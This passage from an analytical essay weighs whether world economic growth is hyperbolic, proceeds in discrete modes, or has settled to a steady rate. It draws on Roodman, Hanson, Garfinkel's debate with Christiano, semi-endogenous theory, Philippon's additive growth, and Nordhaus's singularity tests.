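Supporters can reply that ordinary economic theory predicts acceleration, and that steady growth is the odd case. In the model that Robert Solow built in the 1950s, an economy produces output from labour, capital, skills and technology. People invest part of the output in more capital and skills, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Growth settles at a steady rate because of this assumption. Roodman instead allows output to be invested in all four inputs.

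He illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit of each input and produces one unit of output a year. Over each generation, every input grows by the number of units the economy was producing a year at the start of that generation. In the first generation, labour, capital and skills all double, which alone would double output. Technology also doubles, which doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so every input rises from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold, to 36. The table continues his example for one more generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

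| Generation | Each of the four inputs | Yearly output | Yearly output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1st | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2nd | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3rd | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without better technology, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. With it, output multiplies by 4, then 9, then 49.

The example leaves out the possibility that ideas get harder to find. Let φ describe how the level of technology affects the amount of new technology that a given amount of research spending produces. If φ is zero, this yield stays the same as technology advances, and if φ is negative, each advance makes the next one more expensive. Roodman's estimate of B implies a φ of about 0.2 over the long run, with a standard error of 0.18, so yields were roughly constant. American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest a φ of about −3, which means yields fell steeply.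 But with Roodman's illustrative values for the other inputs, the system remains explosive for any φ above −9, because a growing economy spends ever more on research.

That result also requires population to grow in response to output. If population changes independently of output, the threshold in the same equations moves from −9 to about −1.6, and the American figure falls on the side where growth settles down. Falling birth rates therefore weaken the theoretical case as well as the historical one.

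Roodman also ran the four-input model from a simulated Stone Age with many people and little of anything else. He chose starting values that made output barely move for centuries and then shoot up around 1800. When he lowered the starting stocks of capital, skills and technology by a third of one percent, the economy never escaped poverty. Such a model can reproduce a long stagnation followed by a takeoff, but it is far too sensitive to its starting values to explain why the takeoff came when it did.

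His simulation of an economy that exhausts its natural resources, described earlier, extends this model. A fixed stock of resources slows growth a little without preventing the explosion. He then let the stock renew itself by 0.1% a year while production used it up. For most of the simulation, renewal outpaced use, and the extra resources made the explosion happen about a thousand years earlier. The economy then collapsed completely, because production needs every input.

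The people in this simulation never change their behaviour, even as the resources run out, and Roodman hopes that this makes the collapse unrealistic. But both versions begin with a long period of almost no growth followed by a steep climb, so a forecaster could not tell from a good fit to past output which ending to expect.

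## The view that growth came in separate steps

Roodman's equation underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it in the late twentieth. A smoothly accelerating curve would produce both errors if growth had jumped from one steady rate to another, because the curve would lag behind the jump and keep accelerating afterwards. Historians have long divided the past into hunting, farming and industry. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson turned that division into a model of world output. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this before.

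### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson took DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the figures before 10,000 BC with newer ones. In his model, each growth mode grows exponentially at its own fixed rate. A fast new mode starts out too small to affect total output much, but it keeps growing at the same rate until it dominates the economy. His preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest | Growth in output it brought | Speed compared with the mode before |
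|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold | 150 times (compared with brain size) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 590-fold | 140 times |

No human economy came before hunting, so Hanson compared the hunting economy's growth with that of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

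The row for industry looks odd, because world output has never doubled in 6.3 years and factories were common long before 2020. Both numbers come from the way Hanson joins the modes together. If x is the old mode and y the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, form. When a is 1, it is ordinary addition. The higher a is, the sharper the transition. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). The table gives that weight for Hanson's two transitions and for ordinary addition.

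| Size of the new mode relative to the old | Hunting to farming (a = 2.4) | Ordinary addition (a = 1) | Farming to industry (a = 0.094) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | almost 0 | 0.1% | 34% |
| One tenth | 0.4% | 9% | 45% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 99.6% | 91% | 55% |

Farming hardly affected growth until it was nearly as large as hunting, and then it became dominant. Hanson attributes this to the two competing for the same land and labour. Industry affected growth when it was still tiny, and its influence has risen slowly ever since. He suggests that farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques spread to farms. On this account, the world is still halfway through the transition, which is why output takes much longer than 6.3 years to double.

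With a as low as 0.094, though, x and y are no longer measurable amounts. When they are equal, the formula gives a total about 1,600 times either one. Hanson looked for something real that grew at the new rate before the economy did. He found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He considers this only weak evidence that the industrial mode is really about how scientific knowledge spreads.

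By Hanson's measure, the three-mode model differed from the data by 1.7% on average, and the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004, by 10%. But the three-mode model has eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each mode, and two values of the parameter *a*), while a hyperbola has three at most. A plain sum of three exponentials fitted visibly worse than the three-mode model. A plain sum of four fitted almost as well, but only by adding a mode between farming and industry with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson found hard to interpret.

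Hanson also checked what the models would have forecast from data ending in 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and on DeLong's figures it grew 37-fold. The three-mode model, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right, but it put the transition around 2060 instead of 2020.

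Growth since then has also been slower than this model predicts. Its fitted values imply that world output should now be growing at about 5.7% a year and doubling in roughly 12 years. That is far above the IMF's figure of 3.1% for 2026, even allowing for differences between data compilers. Like Roodman's hyperbola, the model describes the size of the past economy well but overstates current growth.

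### Extrapolating to the next mode

If the economy has changed modes before, it might do so again. Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the factor of each earlier speed-up gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Even at the slowest of these rates, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. In his illustration, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

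The three answers agree closely, and Hanson remarks on how precise the estimate seems, but it rests on only two transitions between economies. The third speed-up compares economic growth with brain growth, which Hanson notes are not directly comparable. Two cases are weak evidence about a third. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a conventional 95% prediction range for the next doubling time, based on the two economic transitions, runs from about an hour to about a decade. The top of that range is longer than industry's doubling time, so the range includes the possibility of no speed-up.

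The forecast also depends on how the model joins the modes. With the sum of four exponentials, the same method gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an announcement of an early version, gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of the final version gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years", and a later post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggests about a month. The evidence about past transitions barely changed between these forecasts.

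The date of the next transition is even harder to predict. If the industrial mode had ended after total output grew by as much as it did under hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson finished the paper. Counting each mode's growth only while it was the largest mode gives 2067 or 2075. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a later essay on the same idea, calls the information about the time between transitions extremely sparse.

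Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about possible explosive growth this century, accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. But in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern. A new mode needs its own cause, which the model doesn't specify. Hanson suggests that a mode becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That could explain why faster growth did not begin earlier, but nobody knows whether there is another threshold or where it would be.

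### Where the ancient figures come from

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel compared the single law of acceleration with the possibility that growth changed once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He found that the evidence supports the one-off change at least as well, mainly because there is so little reliable evidence from before the change.

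As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph. Kremer took them from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). So a curve that fits a dozen points from those millennia may not be supported by a dozen separate observations.

Other well-known series are not independent checks. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of notes to a book on the long-term future, finds that Maddison made some estimates of his own but relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. DeLong used the same population figures as Kremer. Hanson (2000) describes how DeLong converted them into output using a relation between population growth and income per person that he had found in data from roughly 1850 to 1950. An error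 in ancient population growth therefore produces an error in ancient income. Hanson and Roodman base their different conclusions about the shape of past growth largely on the same guesses.

There is even less evidence for Hanson's hunting mode. He puts the number of humans at about 10,000 two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, then switches to McEvedy and Jones's estimates, at 4 million in 10,000 BC. Those three points alone give one doubling every 230,000 years, almost exactly what he reports for the whole mode. Some of this data comes from genetic evidence, which a commenter on Garfinkel's post warned against using in this way. Geneticists estimate an "effective" population size, which reflects genetic diversity and can fall while the number of people rises, for instance when one growing tribe wipes out another. Garfinkel agreed that his own genetic datasets were probably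 of little use for estimating total population.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, points out that McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below a million to the nearest hundred thousand. A country that grew from 140,000 people to 160,000 would appear to double, from 0.1 to 0.2 million, and one that grew from 160,000 to 240,000 would appear not to grow at all. Economists often assume that measurement errors are unrelated to the true value, which lets them predict roughly how the errors will distort a result. That assumption fails here because rounding errors depend on the true value.

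### The population of the year 1

The main evidence that growth sped up between the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution is that population seems to have grown faster after the year 1 than before it. In Kremer's series, the population is 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended continuous acceleration in the discussion under Garfinkel's post, conceded that the apparent speedup could disappear if the figure for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5.

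The table shows the effect of changing only that figure. For each value, it gives the average doubling times on either side, the exponent B of the hyperbola through all three points, and the length of the next doubling on that curve. The calculations leave out random shocks.

| People in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to year 1 (years) | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 (years) | B | Next doubling after 1500 (years) |
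|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 million (1.5 times more) | 1,670 | 2,030 | −0.09 | 2,140 |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 | 1,130 | 0.20 | 970 |
| 113 million (1.5 times fewer) | 2,070 | 790 | 0.39 | 530 |
| 77 million (2.2 times fewer) | 2,350 | 610 | 0.55 | 300 |

If the population in the year 1 was 255 million, growth slowed afterwards, but if it was 113 million, the growth rate more than doubled. The growth rate after the year 1 is far more sensitive to an error in this estimate because the error is spread over only 1,500 years instead of 10,000. An error of a factor of 1.5 changes the average annual rate by 0.027 percentage points after the year 1 but by only 0.004 before it, and the rates themselves are well below 0.1%.

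The last row uses the population for the year 1 that would give Roodman's exponent of 0.55. Its curve takes about 300 years to double after 1500, slightly longer than the actual doubling in Kremer's series. With Kremer's own figure for the year 1, the curve would take 970 years to double, and the growth after 1500 would look like a break with the past. The two population figures differ by a factor of 2.2, and Christiano thought it very plausible that the true error was twofold or more.

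He also illustrated the point by projecting later growth rates backwards. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 0, which is impossible. If it only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the figure is about 100-fold. Kremer's series shows roughly 40-fold growth over those 10,000 years, and bad data could explain the gap between 40 and 100.

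Garfinkel also ran a regression to estimate the acceleration exponent, b, using population figures that begin in 10,000 BC. With data up to 1700, b lay roughly between −0.2 and 0.5, so growth could have been exponential. It became clearly positive only when he included data up to about 1750. When he gave more weight to longer periods, b was positive for most starting lengths of the series, but mainly because of a single observation covering 10,000 to 5000 BC, which roughly marks the beginning of farming. Without that observation, there was again no evidence of acceleration until about the Industrial Revolution.

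The same regression, fitted to the full record, gives a positive b whenever growth has risen and stayed higher. If population had been constant until 1700 and had then grown by 2% a year, b would be positive even though growth accelerated only once. Both sides therefore expect a positive exponent for all of history.

### Radiocarbon dates and the Chinese record

Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations by counting radiocarbon-dated charcoal, bones and other remains in a region. They take a rise in the number of dated remains as a sign of more people, after correcting for the greater chance that older remains have been destroyed. Because this method doesn't rely on McEvedy and Jones, it could in principle settle the question.

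The graphs that Garfinkel examined mostly show population growing in large bursts of up to a few thousand years, then levelling off or falling. The researchers who made the graphs often attribute these bursts to the start of intensive farming. During the bursts, population grew about as fast as standard estimates show world population growing from the year 1 to 1500. This counts against hyperbolic growth, under which populations should have grown much more slowly when they were smaller. It fits better with the view that farming suddenly raised growth, at a different time in each region.

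Christiano was unconvinced. When he simulated continuous acceleration with random shocks, individual runs looked much like these graphs, and two unrelated curves joined together will fit almost any of them well. He also doubted that the number of remains tracks population when people are changing how they live, since settled farmers who build in new ways may leave more behind than the same number of wandering hunters. Garfinkel replied that researchers generally trust radiocarbon dates more than the genetic data, but he put the chance that the dates are useless for this question at about one in three. He also admitted that he had read the graphs by eye and had done no statistical analysis.

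Archaeologists were already arguing about using summed radiocarbon dates to estimate past populations. Contreras and Meadows (2014), in *Summed radiocarbon calibrations as a population proxy*, critically examined the method using simulations. More recently, Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, combined a worldwide database of dates with a dataset on past land use to find out how often populations fell after farming arrived. They note that researchers have inferred a boom followed by a bust in several places, but do not yet know whether early farming itself tends to cause this pattern. If it does, regional growth after farming was neither a steady exponential nor a smooth hyperbola.

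The forager period is no clearer. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago. As support, he cited work against a sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He described the change to farming as about as smooth as the change to industry, but his original fit had made the change to farming much sharper.

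China also has written records. Christiano considered the Chinese population series the only one in Garfinkel's review that should count as evidence on its own. He expected Roodman's model to fit it better than a set of exponentials once both allowed for measurement error, but he did not test this. But the record is uncertain. Garfinkel recalled that estimates of China's population made as late as the 1970s differed by up to 15%.

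A slowdown can also appear in one data series and not in another. McEvedy and Jones estimate almost no growth in world population from about 200 to 500 AD, according to *The lost millennium*, an essay on weak growth in that period. HYDE, a more recent reconstruction of past population and land use, does not show this stagnation. Anyone testing whether growth was rising steadily before the modern era first has to choose between them.

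### Whether the Industrial Revolution was a single change

The older data are of little help in settling the dispute, so much of the argument is about what happened after 1500 and why. Christiano mainly objects that three separate exponentials have many more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, yet describe the centuries after 1500 very badly. The growth rate rose over several hundred years, with no single jump. Hanson had run into the same problem, so he needed either a fourth exponential or a very gradual transition.

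Garfinkel replied that a change from one kind of economy to another need not look like two exponentials added together, especially when it spreads unevenly around the world. The transfer of crops such as maize and potatoes from the Americas also gave population a large boost after 1500, which he saw as a fluke that hides the underlying pattern. He thought growth before industry was most likely messy, with some rough upper limit on its speed, and did not insist that earlier eras followed clean exponentials.

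This reply preserves the idea of a single transition but makes it harder to test. Christiano argued that a model which allows revolutions without specifying their timing or size gives no grounds for ruling out another one soon. His forecast from history was only "maybe, maybe not", but he thought even this was an important correction to the habit of assuming the future will resemble the recent past.

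Garfinkel's stronger reasons for favouring a single change come from economic historians, most of whom, as far as he could tell, see the Industrial Revolution as a break. One of them, Robert Allen, starts his account with a trade boom that raised wages in England. High wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and invention then became self-sustaining and spread abroad. Garfinkel adds that farming economies were limited by getting nearly all their energy from plants, whether people ate them, fed them to animals or burned them, until fossil fuels removed that limit.

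A law based on world population also has trouble explaining where growth happened. China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people as Britain, yet Britain produced far more of the important inventions. Modern countries also grow at very different rates for reasons other than size. For much of their history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea because of differences in their institutions. If bad institutions can hold back one country, similar barriers might once have held back all of them.

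*Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone, 2021) uses newer British and Dutch data to find that neither country had strong, sustained growth in output per person before 1750, and perhaps not before 1800. Earlier gains came in bursts of a few decades, separated by long periods of stagnation. This counts against the idea that living standards built up gradually, but the single law describes total output, which can accelerate through population growth while output per person stays flat.

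Defenders of continuous acceleration can treat the British lead as chance. Christiano estimated that Roodman's model, started from the year 1000, leaves the date of the takeoff uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years. Given that uncertainty, he found it unremarkable that Europe industrialized a few centuries before China, and he thought China would probably have followed soon enough. Garfinkel thought China was further from industrializing. Its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, but he attributed much of this growth to American crops grown on poor land. He cited estimates that China's industrial output fell by half between 1600 and 1840, while income per person fell by a quarter.

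Christiano also questioned the long list of differences between farming and industrial societies, which includes energy, schooling, finance, attitudes to progress and organised research. He argued that if many separate things drive growth, they should change at different times and make overall growth smoother. He added that coal can't explain the early acceleration, which began well before coal mattered much. Garfinkel accepted the point about coal, but answered that these changes happened within the same few centuries and that some probably caused others. This answer describes the history fairly but doesn't explain why the changes came together.

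### What would count as a good fit

Roodman, who also joined the discussion, first objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). Any positive B leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55, so evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against a singularity. Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. Garfinkel's regression up to 1700 did rule out B = 1, but its upper limit of 0.5 is close to Roodman's estimate, and its lower limit is below zero.

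Roodman also objected that Hanson and Garfinkel had not properly specified the errors in their models. If population is modelled as a curve plus an unspecified error, any curve fits, because the error can make up the difference. A real test has to state how large the errors should be and whether one error makes the next more likely. For example, if an S-curve levels off in 1950 but population keeps growing, every later error will have the same sign, and that pattern is evidence against the curve. Roodman said Kremer was the only earlier author he had found who specified the errors properly.

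By this standard, his own model has a weakness. It repeatedly underestimated the early industrial economy, and he concluded that growth may well have come in episodes rather than as random variation around one smooth trend. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. But he lacked a satisfactory equation for them. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that industry was already growing at its own steady rate 12,000 years ago, or two million in Hanson's version, and was merely too small to notice. He wanted a theory in which the state of the economy brings about the next mode.

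Garfinkel pointed to models in which growth changes mode. In one type, an industrial sector becomes worthwhile once technology reaches a certain level, and then outgrows farming. In another, an increase in machinery makes education worthwhile, and education then speeds up growth. He didn't claim that any of these models was correct, only that economists can easily model such a change. He would call the record consistent with hyperbolic growth only if the estimate of b, based on accurate population data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic treatment of random shocks, were not significantly below 0.5. His own regression used a simple error model, and he gave it little weight because the data were so poor.

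Nobody in the exchange thought that separate steps made rapid growth impossible. Roodman noted that if a new mode doubled output in days or weeks, another could follow within days and double it in seconds, which leads back to something like a singularity. Garfinkel thought that, since growth has jumped twice, the probability of at least one more jump should be above 50%, although lower than a hyperbola implies. With only two past cases, that estimate depends heavily on prior assumptions, and it includes no date for the next jump.

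The ancient record is good enough to reject a constant growth rate for the whole period since 10,000 BC. At the average rate before the year 1, the 170 million people Kremer estimates for that year would have become about 360 million by now instead of 8.3 billion, and no plausible error in the ancient figures could close that gap. But the record can't show whether growth was already accelerating between early farming and 1500, because a twofold error in the population estimate for the year 1 is enough to give either answer. If growth is hyperbolic, doubling times should keep shrinking, so slow growth over the next twenty years would be evidence against the hyperbolic model. If growth comes in steps, doubling times can stay the same for generations and then fall sharply, and the length of the latest doubling is almost no help in predicting when.

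## The view that growth has settled at a steady rate

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, notes that standard economic models assume steady growth in productivity and incomes. People who expect steady growth can accept that growth accelerated in the past, whether in steps or along a curve. They argue that whatever caused the acceleration stopped operating in the twentieth century.

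### How the demographic transition broke the loop

The demographic transition, a country's shift from high birth and death rates to low ones, ended the loop in which more output fed more people and more people had more ideas. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows unusually fast for some decades until birth rates fall too.

Alexander, who labels his account very speculative, describes the same two stages as Kremer's full model. Output first grew faster than population, and then better-off parents had fewer children. He reckons the first stage happened because a population can at most double every generation, even with unlimited food, which is just under 3% a year if a generation lasts 25 years. In England, income per person began its lasting rise around 1650.

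Machines such as tractors took over much of the work that the missing people would have done, but they couldn't invent anything. The economy could therefore keep growing without a matching rise in the number of inventors. Alexander dates the end of the hyperbola to about 1900 for Britain and about 1960 for the world.

These dates fit the theory only roughly. Most new technology comes from a few rich countries, where population growth slowed earlier than elsewhere and a growing share of people went into research. Rising output could still pay for more research after 1960, but the doubling time of world output stopped falling at about that time, which suggests that hiring more researchers was not enough to make up for slower population growth.

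### World output since 2019

Roodman's data end in 2019, so we can test his curve against later years, which it was not fitted to. The table compares actual growth with the line that reaches infinity in 2047. Growth rates up to 2024 come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025), and the last two come from The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

| Year | Actual growth | Growth on the line | Actual output (2019 = 100) | Output on the line |
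|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7% | 6.8% | 97 | 107 |
| 2021 | 6.6% | 7.1% | 104 | 114 |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 108 | 123 |
| 2023 | 3.5% | 7.7% | 111 | 132 |
| 2024 | 3.3% | 8.0% | 115 | 143 |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 8.4% | 119 | 155 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 8.8% | 123 | 169 |

Actual growth averaged 3.0% a year. At that rate output doubles in 23.6 years, so the doubling that began in 2019 would end around 2043. For it to end by 2028, as the line implies, output would now have to grow another 63% in two years. The IMF expects growth of 3.4% in 2027.

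The pandemic accounts for little of the gap, since growth averaged 3.4% from 2022 to 2026, compared with about 8% on the line. Weighting countries differently doesn't close the gap either. For its headline figure, the IMF weights countries by what their incomes buy locally, which gives more influence to fast-growing poorer countries. At market exchange rates, the figures in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, imply growth of 19% over the seven years and a doubling time of 27.5 years. On that measure, growth averaged 2.4% from 2008 to 2017, and the IMF projects 2.4% again for 2031.

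Seven years of data are enough to reject the line but not every hyperbola, because with a small acceleration exponent B the growth rate would barely have risen in that time. A growth mode that has not yet ended would also look like this.

### What sets the steady rate

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, gives a reason for growth to settle down and a formula for the rate. Let A be the level of technology and R the number of researchers. Technology improves according to

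dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where θ is a constant, and λ (the response to research effort) and β (how fast ideas get harder to find) have the same meaning as in GovAI's software model. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = θ × R^λ / A^β

More researchers raise the growth rate, and better technology lowers it, because the easier discoveries have already been made. If the research workforce grows at a steady rate n, the top of the fraction grows at λn and the bottom at βg. The growth rate stays constant only when the two are equal:

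g = λn / β

An economy that starts at a different rate moves towards this one. If technology improves faster than λn/β, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If it improves more slowly, progress speeds up.

If the returns ratio λ/β is 1, technology doubles about every 35 years when the research workforce grows by 2% a year, and about every 70 years when it grows by 1%. In this theory, a one-time doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress only temporarily, because technology can keep growing only if research does.

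Total output also grows because there are more workers. If researchers are a fixed share of the population and capital plays no part, output grows at n + λn/β. With a returns ratio of 1 and today's population growth of 0.83%, that is 1.7% a year, a doubling time of 42 years. Actual growth is nearly twice as fast. Supporters of the theory can attribute the gap to the rising share of people who do research, and to poorer countries adopting technology already in use elsewhere. Neither can continue forever, so the theory predicts that growth will slow from today's 3% as the share of researchers levels off and population growth falls.

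The UN expects world population to stop growing in the 2080s. If the research workforce stops growing too, the theory no longer gives a steady growth rate. A^β then rises by a fixed amount each year, much as Y^(−B) falls by a fixed amount each year in hyperbolic growth. Each doubling of technology takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and growth starts at 2%, the first doubling takes 50 years and the next takes 100.

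A shrinking research workforce is worse for growth. If λ and β are both 1, technology starts out growing at 2% a year, and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology will never exceed three times its present level.

Much depends on whether ideas get harder to find. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on computer chips, whose transistor counts have doubled roughly every two years. They found that the resources needed to keep up this pace may have grown 18-fold since the 1970s. Alexey Guzey and others objected that this result depends on treating a constant doubling time as the natural standard. If one instead counts the transistors added each year, each researcher now adds far more than before.

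### Growth by constant increments

Philippon makes a similar point about whole economies. He studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital can't explain. He finds that it grows by a constant amount, not by a constant percentage as textbooks assume.

If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then. That was growth of 2.45% at first, but only about 1.2% once productivity had doubled, about forty years later. Economists who expected a constant percentage saw a slowdown, although the yearly gains had not shrunk.

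Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to American data from 1947 to 1983 and projected both to 2019. Both fitted the early years about equally well, but the straight line's forecast was much more accurate. He then repeated the exercise for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating each trend as new data arrived and forecasting ten years ahead. The additive (straight-line) model was more accurate in every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger on average. Taiwan is a good test because its productivity grew so fast that the two curves soon separate, and the exponential forecasts there were also far too high.

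Growth in output per hour slows less than growth in productivity, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital per worker. In Philippon's model, output per hour eventually rises with productivity to the power 1/(1−α), where α is capital's share of income. With α at 0.3, output per hour follows the growth law of a hyperbola but with an exponent B of −0.7. Each doubling takes 1.62 times as long as the one before, compared with 0.68 times on Roodman's line. If the American trend continues, the next doubling of output per hour after 2019 will take about 70 years, rather than the roughly 55 it would take at a constant growth rate. Living standards still rise by larger amounts each year, even as the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

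To compare the exponential and additive models, Philippon imagines that the American productivity boom of the 1930s, which he links to electrification, had come twenty years earlier. If progress were exponential, the head start would have kept compounding and American output per hour would be twice as high today. In the additive model it would be about 15% higher, which he finds much more believable.

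However, Philippon finds breaks in the straight line, in Britain in the second half of the seventeenth century and around 1830, and in the United States around 1930. The new yearly gains were 0.35%, 0.82% and 3.3% of productivity at the time, respectively. Percentage growth slows within each period, but the jumps have become larger. He puts the chance of another break at 0.5% to 1% a year, so his results largely fit the view that growth rises in separate steps. They fit less well with the view that today's percentage growth rate will last. In the euro area and Japan, even the yearly gains have shrunk by more than half since 1990.

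Constant gains are also harder to explain when the number of researchers keeps rising. The semi-endogenous equation produces them if β is 1 and the research workforce is constant. If the workforce grows, something else has to offset the extra effort, and Philippon mentions strongly diminishing returns as one possibility. His case for additive growth, however, is mainly that it forecasts well.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

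Philippon doubts that productivity in services could grow exponentially "short of a true AI revolution". Nordhaus asked what the economic statistics would look like if such a revolution were on its way.

His model has two inputs: labour, which stays fixed or grows slowly, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, information capital gets so cheap that its share of total cost shrinks towards zero, and labour limits growth. If it is above 1, producers shift towards information capital until it accounts for nearly all costs. They then invest output in more information capital, which keeps improving, and growth accelerates.

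Nordhaus simulated the second case with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. He calls this a singularity and dates it from the year growth passes 20%, which is lower than the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. In his equation, the growth rate eventually doubles about every seven years, so output grows doubly exponentially but never becomes infinite at a finite date.

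He then applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
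| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | The ratio has slowly fallen since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | The share is rising slowly | Positive |
| Productivity speeds up in industries that use computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test checks whether official statistics miss improvements in computers. If they did, the industries that buy computers should show gains that their recorded inputs can't explain.

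In the simulation, growth passes 20% once capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would not reach that level until around 2100, and information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive. They also assume that the elasticity stays constant, although he sees no reason why it should and finds signs that it has risen. If AI makes it easier to replace workers, trends from before AI could badly overstate how long these changes will take.

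In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter agreed that the tests are evidence against an early singularity but put the chance of one by 2100 at only somewhat below half. They also objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly short stretch of data and on strong assumptions about the form technological change would take.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is a successor to Nordhaus's tests. It follows twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus, but drops his test of capital relative to output because that ratio might well fall in a real takeoff if each machine produced more and more. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, hold that trend flat from its 2010 level, and simulate the range of values that ordinary fluctuations would produce. A recent value in the top 5%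 of that range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one in the next 15% counts as mild evidence.

In the July 2026 update, output growth, both measures of productivity growth and three other indicators were neutral. Real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of information capital gave mild evidence. The two strong results were for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business capital. Both continue upward trends that began before 2019. Because the method holds the trend flat after 2010, an indicator can receive a strong rating just by continuing its earlier trend. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The economy's composition is changing without a change in its growth rate, as in Nordhaus's original results.

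### How bottlenecks would limit AI

If the elasticity is below 1, AI could improve enormously without much effect on growth. Nordhaus remarks that people can't eat what their phones produce. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since developed it as the idea of "weak links", named after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

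Suppose half of all production costs go on tasks AI learns to do for free, and half on tasks it can't do at all. Every product needs both in fixed proportions. If the workers who did the first half move to the second, twice as many people do the work that limits production, so output doubles but rises no further. If the workers can't move, output doesn't rise at all.

In general, if tasks that make up a share c of costs become free, the remaining tasks don't improve, and workers can move to them, output is multiplied by

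(1 − c)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is 0 for fixed proportions, and the formula holds for any value below 1.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These gains are large enough that a bottleneck doesn't rule out a period of very fast growth. A tenfold rise over thirty years would mean growth of 8% a year, and over eight years it would mean 33%, which is explosive by the usual definition. But the rise happens only once, and afterwards output grows only as fast as the remaining tasks improve.

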